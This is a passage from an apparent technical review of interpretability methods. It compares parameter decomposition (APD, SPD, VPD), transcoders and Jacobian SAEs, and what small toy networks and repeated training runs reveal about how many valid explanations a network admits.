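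Minimality needs simplicity beside it because minimality counts components, and the undivided network uses only one. Braun and colleagues derive the balance between the two from the length of a description. Suppose you want to describe which components the network uses on an input. Each active component costs log₂C bits to name and α bits for every unit of rank, so the total is

cost(x) = Σ (log₂C + α · rank(P_c))

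where the sum runs over active components. If α is zero, the cheapest description has a single component, the whole network. As α grows without limit, every component breaks up into pieces of rank one. The size of the parts therefore depends partly on a number that the researcher picks.

APD has practical weaknesses that limited it to toy models. Every component takes as much memory as the network itself. For the 67-million-parameter model, which has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers. The results also depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Finally, gradients can be a poor estimate of an ablation's effect. For example, if an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient is close to zero, even though removing a component entirely might move the attention elsewhere.

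### The lookup table

APD's minimality loss tests one set of weights per input, the sum of the selected components. This allows decompositions that are unrelated to how the network computes its outputs. In an appendix, Braun and colleagues imagine training a separate expert network from scratch for each task the target network can do. They use the experts as components and add a last component equal to the target's weights minus the weights of all the experts. The components then sum exactly to the target's weights, and on any input a single expert gives the right output.

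The VPD paper takes this to its extreme, with one made-up component for every training input. You can do it with the identity matrix and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let

A = [1 5; 0 0], B = [0 0; 3 1], R = [0 −5; −3 0]

A, B and R sum to I. On (1, 0), A alone returns (1, 0), and on (0, 1), B alone returns (0, 1). R is the remainder, which is unnecessary for both inputs. The 5 and the 3 are arbitrary, so infinitely many such tables have perfect reconstruction and one active component per input.

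We can exclude them by requiring that ablating the unneeded components in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. On (1, 0), B and R are supposedly unimportant, and they cancel if both are kept. But removing only R gives (A + B)(1, 0) = (1, 3), and removing only B gives (1, −3), both of which are wrong. So all three components count as important on this input, and the table loses its advantage.

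The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input. If the unneeded components make no difference, the network should get both inputs right when it has both sets. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to use this to build up from single inputs to whole behaviours. In the example, A explains the output on (1, 0) and B explains the output on (0, 1), but A and B together give the wrong answer on both inputs.

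Testing a single mask is weak in practice too, not only in the theoretical extreme of lookup tables. The VPD paper also measures how well its network does when only the important pieces are kept, but deliberately leaves this measure out of the training loss. Including it made near-perfect scores easy to reach, and the paper doesn't take such scores as a sign that the decomposition captured more of the computation.

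The APD paper already stated the any-combination demand, but APD only estimates it through gradients. APD also assumes what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, which means that a network's mechanisms add together in weight space. If a real network's mechanisms don't combine this way, no list of components will meet the demand. Braun and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether mechanisms add together in networks larger than toy models.

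### Random ablations and causal importance

SPD makes the parts smaller. It splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes along one direction, u_c. Storing one subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix therefore takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the decomposition can represent a layer with more mechanisms than dimensions. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into full components.

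Each piece has a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on each input, and a small trained network predicts it. The importance sets the range within which the piece must be ablatable. SPD multiplies the piece by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays whole. If g_c is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.95 allows ablation by up to 5%. The ideal is that the output stays the same for every possible choice of all the r_c at once. That would take infinitely many tests, so SPD draws a fresh random choice at each training step. Its loss has four terms, combined with adjustable weights:

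L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ)²

L_stochastic = D( f(x|W′), f(x|W) )

L_layerwise = the same as L_stochastic, but with masks in one matrix at a time

L_importance = Σ |g_c(x)|ᵖ

N is the number of weights, and W′ is the network with its pieces masked. Without the last term, the importance network could rate everything as important and pass every test.

This design removes most of APD's practical problems. SPD has no k to choose, and it measures ablations directly instead of estimating them from gradients. Almost every piece receives a training signal on every input, not only the top k. Because the pieces have rank one from the start, SPD also drops the simplicity loss, which pushed APD's components towards smaller weights while the faithfulness loss pushed them back.

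Unlike the L1 penalty on an SAE, the importance loss doesn't depend on size. If you cut a needed piece in half, both halves are still needed, so the loss goes up.

Even when the pieces are fixed, their importance values may not be unique. Suppose two pieces each contribute 1 to a sum, and the network caps the sum at 1. Removing either piece leaves the output unchanged, but removing both does not. Importances of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ each all pass the test. With p = 2, the loss is lowest when both importances are ½ (0.5 against 1). With p = 0.4, it is lowest when one is 1 and the other is 0 (1 against 1.52), but either piece can be the one with importance 1. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training because the loss is easier to optimise when p is larger.

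### What happens to feature splitting

The transcoder loss allowed feature splitting in the layer that writes v for anything blue. The SPD paper argues that parameter decomposition prevents this, since extra specialised components would no longer sum to the weights. The following calculation with the coloured shapes, which is not from that paper, shows that this argument needs a qualification.

The layer's matrix is v times a row that gives 1 on "blue" and 0 on everything else. It can be split into three pieces, one for each blue shape. The piece for blue squares is v times a row that gives ⅓ on "blue", ⅔ on "square", and −⅓ on both "circle" and "triangle". This row gives 1 on a blue square and 0 on the other blue shapes. The pieces for blue circles and blue triangles follow the same pattern, and the three pieces sum exactly to the original matrix.

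So the sum alone doesn't prevent splitting, but the rest of the data does. On a red square, the three pieces give ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. These sum to zero, but removing any one of them would change the output, so all three are important on an input where the unsplit matrix contributes nothing. Minimality therefore rejects the split. If the training data contained only blue things, each input would need exactly one piece under either decomposition, and minimality wouldn't distinguish between them.

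### The data as part of the criterion

The identity matrix makes the dependence on data easier to see. In a network that is a single linear map, removing a piece changes the output by exactly what the piece contributes. A piece is therefore unimportant only if it contributes nothing, which for a rank-one piece means the input is perpendicular to v_c.

On the input (1, 0), the second standard piece outputs 0, so only the first is important. The two rotated pieces output (0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, −0.48), and both are necessary. On (0, 1), only the second standard piece is important, and both rotated pieces are again necessary. If the data consist of these two inputs, the standard split needs one piece per input and the rotated split needs two.

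If the inputs instead point in all directions equally often, almost every input has some component along any given direction, so both splits need two parts. Allowing a small error doesn't break the tie, because the data look the same from every angle, so rotating the split makes no difference. If the data lay only along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the preference would reverse. The table gives the number of parts each split needs.

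| Decomposition of the identity | Input (1, 0), one mask | Input (1, 0), any combination | Typical input, any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided matrix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup table A, B, R | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard split | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rotated split | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ranking changes with the data even though the matrix is the same in every column. The data distribution is therefore part of the criterion, and any claim about a network's mechanisms is a claim about the network on particular data.

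The tie between rotated splits matters less than it seems, because the pieces always work together and can form one component. Two separate pieces that are both always active have a description length of 2 log₂C + 2α, while a single rank-two component has one of log₂C + 2α. For inputs spread over the plane, the best answer is therefore the undivided matrix, and no axes need to be chosen. For inputs along the axes, the standard split is best, with a description length of log₂C + α. In their SPD experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues treat pieces that are always active together as one component, and say that the pieces need not line up with any particular basis.

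Most cases lie between the two extremes. The VPD paper gives a rule for two equally common pieces of rank one, in a dictionary of k components. If a fraction q of the inputs that need one piece also need the other, merging them shortens the description when

α < (q / (1 − q)) · log₂(k) / 2

With 10,000 components and α = 1, the rule merges pieces that share more than about 13% of their inputs. With α = 10, the threshold is about 60%. The VPD paper mostly studies the pieces without grouping them, and α was not carefully tuned.

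One of the SPD experiments contains a 2-by-2 identity matrix inside a slightly larger network, which stores five features in two dimensions. SPD split the matrix into two rank-one pieces, as its authors expected, and they also expected nearly every piece to be important on every input. Strict minimality allows slightly fewer important pieces, assuming one feature is active at a time and every change in the matrix's output counts. The five features point in five different directions, and a piece is unimportant on a feature if the direction it reads is perpendicular to that feature's direction. Each of the two pieces can be unimportant on only one of the five features. If the features are equally common, the lowest possible average is therefore 8/5, or 1.6 important pieces per input, and ten splits reach it, one for each pair of features. Minimality narrows infinitely many splits to these ten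 but can't choose among them.

Parameter decomposition also doesn't fully solve the problem from the previous section in which everything blue is square and vice versa. If the layer reads only "blue", one decomposition has a single piece that reads "blue". Another has a piece that reads "square" and a second that reads "blue" minus "square". The second piece always reads zero on the training data, so the two decompositions score equally well. Unlike a transcoder, though, parameter decomposition keeps this correction in its list of parts, where someone who examines the unused pieces could find it.

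### What the adversarial version adds

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one pieces, masks and importance loss. To make the sum exact, it adds one more component per matrix, which contains whatever the pieces leave out:

Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ

This remainder always has importance 0, so the ablation tests apply to it in full. They need to cover the remainder because a lookup table's corrections are stored there. An auxiliary loss, L_Δ, penalises the remainder's squared size.

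VPD also gives the network that predicts importance much more information. In SPD, a small network predicted each piece's importance from a single number, that piece's response to the input. VPD instead uses one transformer that takes in the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices. Its stated dimensions imply over 500 million weights, several times as many as the model under study. So even if only a few pieces are active on an input, they are selected by a large network that nobody has interpreted.

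The total loss is

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_stochastic + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_Δ

Its two main additions are the adversarial and frequency terms. The adversarial term uses the same masks as the stochastic one, but a second optimiser chooses the r_c to make the output as wrong as it can:

L_adversarial = max over r of D( f(x|W), f(x|W′(r)) )

Random masks are a weak test when there are thousands of pieces, because harmful combinations can be so rare that random sampling almost never finds them. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial term, an adversary could find masks that made the output worse than random, even though it could ablate only supposedly unimportant pieces.

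On the language model, VPD yielded 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 were important for an average token. How far this carries over to larger models is disputed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that on larger models VPD's parts are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing the model. That paper argues for a competing parameter decomposition, but the VPD paper also lists scaling as unfinished work.

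### Merged mechanisms and the frequency penalty

Limiting each piece to rank one doesn't guarantee that it contains only one mechanism. If two mechanisms write in the same direction u, then

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

and the sum still has rank one. The same happens if they read along the same direction. When the network never uses the two mechanisms on the same input, the merged piece is important whenever either of them is, so merging costs nothing in the importance loss.

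The VPD paper illustrates this with a construction from the post *Ping pong computation in superposition*. The construction fits 64 circuits into layers with 21 neurons, and exactly one circuit is active on each pass through the network. The circuits fall into eight groups, and circuits in the same group share their source or target neurons. A decomposition with 64 pieces and one with eight merged pieces both use one piece per input, so separating the circuits does not lower the importance loss.

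The frequency penalty supplies one. Let s_c be the total importance of piece c over a batch of n tokens, with each value raised to the power p. The penalty is

L_frequency = (1/n) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

It grows slightly faster than s_c, so one piece that is active half the time is penalized more than two that are each active a quarter of the time. Suppose a batch has 6,400 tokens and uses the 64 circuits equally often. Each separate piece is then active 100 times, and the penalty is log₂(101), or about 6.7. Each merged piece is active 800 times, and the penalty is log₂(801), or about 9.6.

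Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument for the logarithm. A rounding error in a piece does damage on every input where the piece is important. To keep the total damage in a batch below a fixed limit, a piece that the network uses often needs more precise numbers, and the extra bits grow with the logarithm of how often it is used. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim this is the best measure of simplicity, and say a principled general measure is still missing. They also saw signs of merging in some VPD runs, where a piece did one job when its reading was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

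The frequency penalty can also split a mechanism into too many pieces. In the coloured-shapes layer with only blue inputs, the single piece that reads "blue" and the three shape-specific pieces tie on importance. The penalty favours the three because each is active less often, even though the layer ignores shape. Frequencies alone don't show whether a piece is one mechanism used in three contexts or three mechanisms merged into one. More varied data would again raise the penalty on the shape-specific pieces, as the red square did. The repeated training runs address how VPD's pieces change with dictionary size in the language model.

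### How much robustness to demand

Taken literally, the any-combination test is too strict. In theoretical models of superposition, where a layer holds more circuits than neurons, inactive circuits still add a little interference to the output. The interference is harmless because the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, and most people would say the network isn't using those circuits. But an adversary can undo the cancellation by removing only the contributions with one sign.

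Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 to an output of size 1, with random signs. Left alone, they add up to about 0.1. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, the remaining 5,000 or so add up to about 5, five times the size of the output. To pass this test, a decomposition would have to mark nearly all 10,000 circuits as important on every input, so it would no longer be a short description.

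VPD addresses this by limiting how closely the adversary can fit a mask to a single input. In the example, the signs differ from input to input, so a mask that does a lot of damage on one input does little on the next, where the 5,000 remaining contributions add up to only about 0.07. But a systematic flaw, such as two pieces that always cancel, shows up on many inputs under the same mask. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use one mask for a whole batch of text. In training, they maintain a set of masks, one for each position in the batch, and keep adjusting them on new text, so no mask can adapt to a single input for long.

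Given enough optimisation steps, even this limited adversary can find ablations of the published decomposition that badly damage the network's predictions. The test measures damage as the KL divergence between the original and ablated networks' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting all the network's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Since a shared mask is supposed to expose systematic flaws, interference noise alone probably doesn't explain these numbers. The authors say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and expect that much better results are possible.

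They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough. In practice, they suggest starting with the ablations someone would want to make and the inputs that person cares about. To remove a model's knowledge of biology, for example, you would ablate the pieces that matter on biology text and check that the model still behaves normally on everything else. This mask is very unlikely to match the interference pattern of an unrelated input, and if it did, the edit would fail on that input and few others. A decomposition is good enough for this purpose if nobody would use the masks that break it.

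The authors accept that a description without the inactive circuits is only mostly faithful to the mechanism, since those circuits do take some part in the computation. The adversary's strength is another tolerance that defines the admissible set, alongside the allowed output error. With a KL limit of 1, the published decomposition passes against a 20-step adversary and fails against a 40-step one.

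## Tests on small networks where the answer is known or can be counted

In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can count the admissible explanations directly. They can also test whether a method recovers the mechanisms of a network where these are already known. The counts are large even under computation-level criteria, though many of the counted explanations are more similar than one would expect from the totals. SPD does well on the recovery tests, but researchers now disagree about the right answer for one of the test networks.

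### Every explanation of a logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring an admissible set directly. They trained small MLPs to compute logic gates, then listed every explanation that passed their tests. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

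In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from circuits. They took each subgraph that connects the inputs to the output, removed everything else, and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as logic gates. For every neuron, they chose a cutoff, treated activations above it as 1 and below it as 0, and assigned a gate that gives the neuron's value from the values of the neurons feeding into it. Across the 85 circuits, they found 45,543 interpretations that fit the data, an average of about 536 per circuit.

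The other search starts from algorithms. It takes a formula for XOR, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. It tests each mapping from steps to neurons with interchange interventions. You run the network on one input, the base, but overwrite a neuron with the value it takes on another input, the source. You then do the same to the matching step of the formula and compare the outputs. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), copying "A or B" from the source changes the formula's output to 1, even though XOR is 0 on both inputs, so the network must also output 1. Two binary inputs give 16 pairs of base and source, and a mapping is perfect if the network's output matches the formula's on all of them. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on the same network and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula.

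All of these tests check more than activations. The circuit test checks only the parts' joint effect on the output, as end-to-end SAE training does. The interpretation test also checks how each neuron's value follows from the values before it, and the interchange test adds interventions. The counts therefore show how many candidates pass computation-level criteria, but not how many more an activation-only criterion would accept. The parts are also the network's own neurons and connections, not learned latents.

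Méloux and colleagues applied the interchange test to a second XOR network, trying all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth. All 56 give the right output on every input, so a test of outputs alone would accept every one. The interchange test rejected 52. The remaining four had 12 mappings in total.

### What raises and lowers the count

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks while changing one thing at a time.

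| Change | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 5 neurons instead of 2 | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Up to four gates learned at once | Count falls | Count falls |
| Noise in the training inputs | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No clear change (9.86 and 9.89) |
| Lower training loss | No clear change once the loss is below 0.1 | Slightly fewer algorithms at 10⁻⁵ and below |

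The circuit counts are lower bounds because in these experiments the researchers skipped circuits that keep 70% or more of the network. Among networks with at least one explanation, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Noise cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The surviving circuits may be larger, which would explain the rise because the number of interpretations grows exponentially with a circuit's size.

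The second row is the most encouraging for larger models. A network with more to do has less spare capacity, so fewer of its subgraphs can do any one task. But the decrease in the number of such subgraphs was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced its output. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

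Choosing the sparsest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more node.

They tested each circuit with a single ablation, removing everything outside it, and didn't try the any-combination test from parameter decomposition. Removing only part of the rest leaves a larger circuit, which the full search of the main example also tested. So anyone with the complete list could work out how many of the 85 circuits pass that test, at least for connections fully present or fully absent.

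### How different the counted explanations are

The appendix to the same paper lists some of the explanations in full, and many of them are near-duplicates. In one of the four formulas that passed the interchange test, the first neuron stands for "A or B" and the second for "not both". In another, the first neuron stands for "neither" and the second for "both", which is the same explanation with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and both contain a redundant step that combines XOR with "A or B". If a gate and its negation count as one, the 12 mappings reduce to six and the four formulas to two.

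The appendix also lists 24 interpretations of one circuit, four for each of six sets of cutoffs. The four interpretations in a set give every neuron the same value on every input and differ only in the names of the gates. For example, a neuron in the second layer receives "not both" and "neither". The first is never 0 when the second is 1, because if neither input is on, they can't both be on. Two gates that differ only on that combination fit the data equally well, so the list includes both.

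The six sets of cutoffs differ for another reason. One neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a high cutoff it means "neither input is 1", and with a low cutoff it means "not both inputs are 1". Its meaning is ambiguous because the neuron roughly counts how many inputs are 1, and an interpretation has to describe that count with a single bit.

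It isn't clear how much removing such duplicates would shrink the other counts. Some ambiguity would remain, since in the second XOR network either of two first-layer neurons can stand for "A or B" and pass the interchange test. But the 45,543 interpretations shouldn't all be treated as rival accounts of what the network does.

### Every subset of units or attention heads

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use interchange interventions, but to find the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each network has six hidden units, so there are only 64 subsets to test. A subset passes if overwriting it with values from another sequence makes the network give that sequence's answer more than 90% of the time.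 All 30 networks do the task perfectly, but the smallest passing subset has two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one.

He and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small and on five models with the same architecture that share a training recipe and differ only in random seed. The task is to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right answer is Mary. From the 144 attention heads in each model, they picked the 14 with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of those heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 Small needs three heads, while each of the other five models needs two.

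These differences show that networks can behave alike without sharing a circuit, but not that any one network has several valid decompositions. Each network may have a single correct explanation, and these explanations may differ because the networks themselves differ.

For a single network, He and colleagues' results suggest the opposite of the XOR counts. In all six language models, the smallest passing set is unique within the pool of 14 heads. In each of the five seed models, it is also the only pair that passes among all 10,296 pairs of heads. Minimality can therefore pick out one answer when the parts are few and fixed in advance.

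But that result depends on the 90% threshold. The three heads in GPT-2 Small succeed 90.5% of the time, and the pairs in two of the other models succeed 90.5% and 90.7% of the time. At a 91% threshold, all three sets fail, and the smallest passing sets are larger. The test also covers only the heads' outputs at the last token, so it shows which heads carry the answer there, but not how earlier parts of the model computed it.

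### A transcoder that memorises

When the researcher specifies the network's weights, there is no doubt about its mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate with two ReLU neurons:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on sparse random inputs learns almost exactly these two latents per coordinate. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of one vector p, which is 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that contributes

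p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This latent fires on p and writes p, but the layer does not treat p specially, so the transcoder has memorised something the layer did not.

It does this because the penalty favours sparsity. Handling p takes three active ordinary latents but only one memorising latent. Olah's version of the L1 penalty roughly counts active latents, so memorising reduces the penalty by about two on each copy of p. The average reduction is proportional to the share of copies times the weight of the penalty, and Olah found that this product controls whether the memorising latent appears. The ordinary latents also change so that they stay off on p. For instance, a latent that reads x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ gives x₁ when only the first coordinate is active and 0 on p.

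Jacobian matching adds this penalty to the loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

On p, each of the first three outputs has derivative 1 with respect to its own input and 0 with respect to the other two. The memorising latent makes all nine derivatives equal to λ. If the ordinary latents are off, the squared differences sum to 3(1 − λ)² + 6λ², which is always at least 2. The memorising latent can therefore reproduce the output on p exactly, but not the derivatives.

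Computing full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah compares how the two Jacobians act on random vectors, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. Adding this term to the loss removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the first three coordinates stayed slightly distorted. Here a computation-level criterion rules out a decomposition that scores better on the usual transcoder loss.

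Olah asks readers to treat all of this as preliminary and describes ways it could fail. A transcoder could get a low penalty in an unintended way, through latents with large weights and very negative offsets, which barely fire but still have large derivatives. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be the wrong goal in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian has one large direction for that feature and nine small ones left over from the others. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce the small directions too.

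### Recovering the expected components

For parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues used trained toy networks. The simplest squeezes a few sparse features into fewer dimensions and then restores them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The expected decomposition has one component per column, because a column matters only when its feature is active.

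Both teams report two scores. For each column of W, they find the component whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction. The first score is the average cosine similarity between the matched columns, and the second is the average length of the components' columns relative to the true ones. A score of 1 is perfect for both.

| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
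|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix in the middle | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix in the middle | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD gets the directions right but makes the components up to about 10% too short, and it fails on the networks with an identity matrix. SPD does well on all four networks and needs less tuning, and its results on the first two are consistent across training seeds. Braun and colleagues call APD's training on the smallest network very brittle. To get the result in the table, they had to compute attributions from the decomposed model instead of the original, a change that didn't help in other settings.

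The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the undivided matrix W, taken as a single component, would also score 1 on both, since each of its columns matches itself. Plots of the individual components show that neither method returned this solution. For SPD, the rank-one limit also helps rule it out. All the columns of a rank-one piece lie along one line, so a single piece can't match two columns that point in unrelated directions.

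Braun and colleagues chose the single-column matrices as the true mechanisms because they sum to W, few of them are needed on any input, and each has rank one. APD optimises these same criteria. A high score therefore shows that training found a decomposition that meets the criteria, which APD doesn't always do. It gives no independent evidence that decompositions meeting these criteria describe how a network computes.

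### More functions than neurons

A harder toy network has 100 input features and a single MLP layer with 50 neurons. It learns to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each feature, so it seems to compute twice as many ReLU functions as it has neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. The run started with 130 components because some always stop being used during training. As a test, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random while keeping the ones responsible for the active features. This usually did little harm, but some components also helped compute the function for a second feature, and removing them raised the error when that feature was active.

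SPD agreed with APD about the layer's first weight matrix, which it split into 100 pieces, one per feature. But APD divided the second matrix into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 rank-one pieces that are active together and so amount to one undivided matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was right, but now think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k, the number of active components. They note as evidence that SPD matches the network's weights more closely and doesn't mix in second features.

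SPD can produce either of the two disputed answers, depending on how heavily its loss penalises importance. If the penalty is too weak, several pieces of the first matrix respond to the same feature. If it is too strong, the second matrix splits into roughly one piece per feature, much like APD's answer. Too strong a penalty also makes the reconstructed output inaccurate, which would give some warning to a researcher who didn't know the right answer.

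The researchers also spread the neurons over several layers. With two layers of 25 neurons, APD still found components that span both, but more of them covered two features instead of one. APD struggled with deeper networks. SPD handled a two-layer network and a three-layer one with 51 neurons and 102 features. In the two-layer network, its pieces were systematically a little too strong, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand. The researchers could see which pieces in different layers belonged together because they already knew the mechanisms.

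### When the answer key is in doubt

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* disputes what this network does. The network gives each feature a random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and reads the features out with the same vectors. Two random vectors of that length aren't quite perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 0.03 in either direction, so every feature leaks slightly into the outputs for the others. If G is the matrix of dot products between the vectors, the residual stream alone returns Gx instead of x. To reach the target, the MLP layer has to supply

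ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − G

So the layer has a second job, to cancel the mixing. The researchers hadn't intended this.

The argument that the network computes 100 functions rested on its error. If a layer used one neuron for each of 50 features and ignored the rest, its average squared error on the active feature would be 1/12, or about 0.083, when features are active one at a time. The trained network gets about 0.06, which suggested that it was sharing neurons among all 100 functions. But when the critics varied the size of M, the network's advantage grew and shrank with it, and it disappeared when they removed M. They also found that the directions the neurons use lie mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. The network seems to beat the simple solution by using the mixing, though the critics don't claim to fully understand how.

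The 100 pieces that APD and SPD found in the first matrix would probably appear whichever side is right. The 100 feature vectors are linearly independent, so for any first matrix, trained or random, you can build one rank-one piece per feature that reads only that feature and writes whatever the full matrix would write for it. An input with one active feature then needs only one piece. Minimality on sparse inputs therefore favours 100 pieces regardless of what the neurons do next, so finding them is not evidence that the layer computes 100 separate functions.

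Even when the right answer for a toy network is undisputed, a method's failure on it is more informative than its success. The network's designer decides which features exist, how often they occur together, and what counts as one mechanism. A method that invents a mechanism for a hand-specified layer can't be trusted to avoid doing so elsewhere, but a method that succeeds may not work as well on a language model. Braun and colleagues say they aim to split networks into individual mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". They may not exist in a language model, because training rewards good predictions and doesn't require the network to consist of separable parts. A method that finds the right parts in networks built from them could also return a list of parts for a network that has none.

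## Repeated training runs on language models

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a language model, so the evidence comes from how well decompositions score and how closely repeated training runs agree. Researchers have compared repeated runs for transcoders and VPD, but there seems to be no published seed comparison for Jacobian SAEs. Most of the figures for Jacobian SAEs and VPD also come only from the researchers who invented those methods.

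### Jacobian SAEs on Pythia

Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million tokens of text. With k = 32, each token has up to 1,024 possible edges between active latents, each corresponding to an entry of the Jacobian. The method doesn't force these entries to exactly zero, so they counted how many exceed small thresholds such as 0.01. On one layer of Pythia 410M, averaged over 10 million tokens, SAEs trained with the penalty had far fewer large entries than ordinary top-k SAEs.

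The best trade-off was at a penalty weight λ of about 0.5 on Pythia 410M and about 1 on Pythia 70M. At those settings, the model's predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. On Pythia 160M, every quality measure fell once λ rose above 1. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs. This is only weak reassurance, because Heap and colleagues found that such scores can be just as high on random networks.

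Jacobian sparsity does better on that test. When Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia models with random weights, the Jacobians were less sparse than on the trained models. The gap was fairly small for ordinary SAEs, but adding the Jacobian sparsity penalty widened it by reducing the large entries much more on the trained model. Comparing SAEs with and without the penalty on the same network is more useful than comparing trained and random networks directly, because general differences in the size of their derivatives matter less. The penalty seems to rely on something the model learned. But many different pairs of dictionaries could pass this test, and we can't tell from it how many candidates remain.

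The drop in quality at high λ is almost entirely in the output SAE, perhaps because the penalty mostly fits that SAE to the input one. Another possible explanation, which Farnik and colleagues don't discuss, is that the penalty shrinks the output SAE's encoder. The Jacobian contains the input SAE's decoder vectors, whose length is fixed at 1, and the output SAE's encoder vectors, whose length is free. Shrinking the output encoder by 10% shrinks every entry of the Jacobian by 10%. It also makes the reconstruction of y about 10% too small, but this adds only about 1% of y's squared size to the error. A little shrinkage therefore always lowers the total loss, but only in the output SAE.

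Shrinkage can't explain most of the drop in large entries at moderate λ, because halving the entries this way would produce an error equal to a quarter of y's squared size. It might explain much of the damage at high λ. A researcher could test this by multiplying the output latents by a constant after training and seeing whether the quality recovers.

For the admissible set, the more important comparison would be between two input SAEs trained from the same seed, one with the penalty and one without. If they were nearly identical, the penalty would be selecting an output dictionary for each input dictionary, and the input dictionaries would still differ across seeds, as ordinary SAEs do. Farnik and colleagues give some support for this outcome, finding that more of the relationships between latents are linear with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones. In a linear layer, the penalty can't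 select an input dictionary.

### Transcoders against SAEs and neurons

The first comparison between transcoders and SAEs slightly favoured transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents as interpretable. Of these, 6 transcoder latents and 16 SAE latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Excluding them widens the gap, to 35 against 22. The raters had invented the circuit method under test, though they didn't know which model each latent came from.

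A year later, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, the skip transcoder paper, again found that transcoders score higher than SAEs on automated interpretability benchmarks. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, accept that result but compare transcoders with the layer's own neurons, a simpler alternative. They keep only the most active neurons on each token, typically 32 to 128, and pass their combined output through a trained linear map to correct for the neurons left out.

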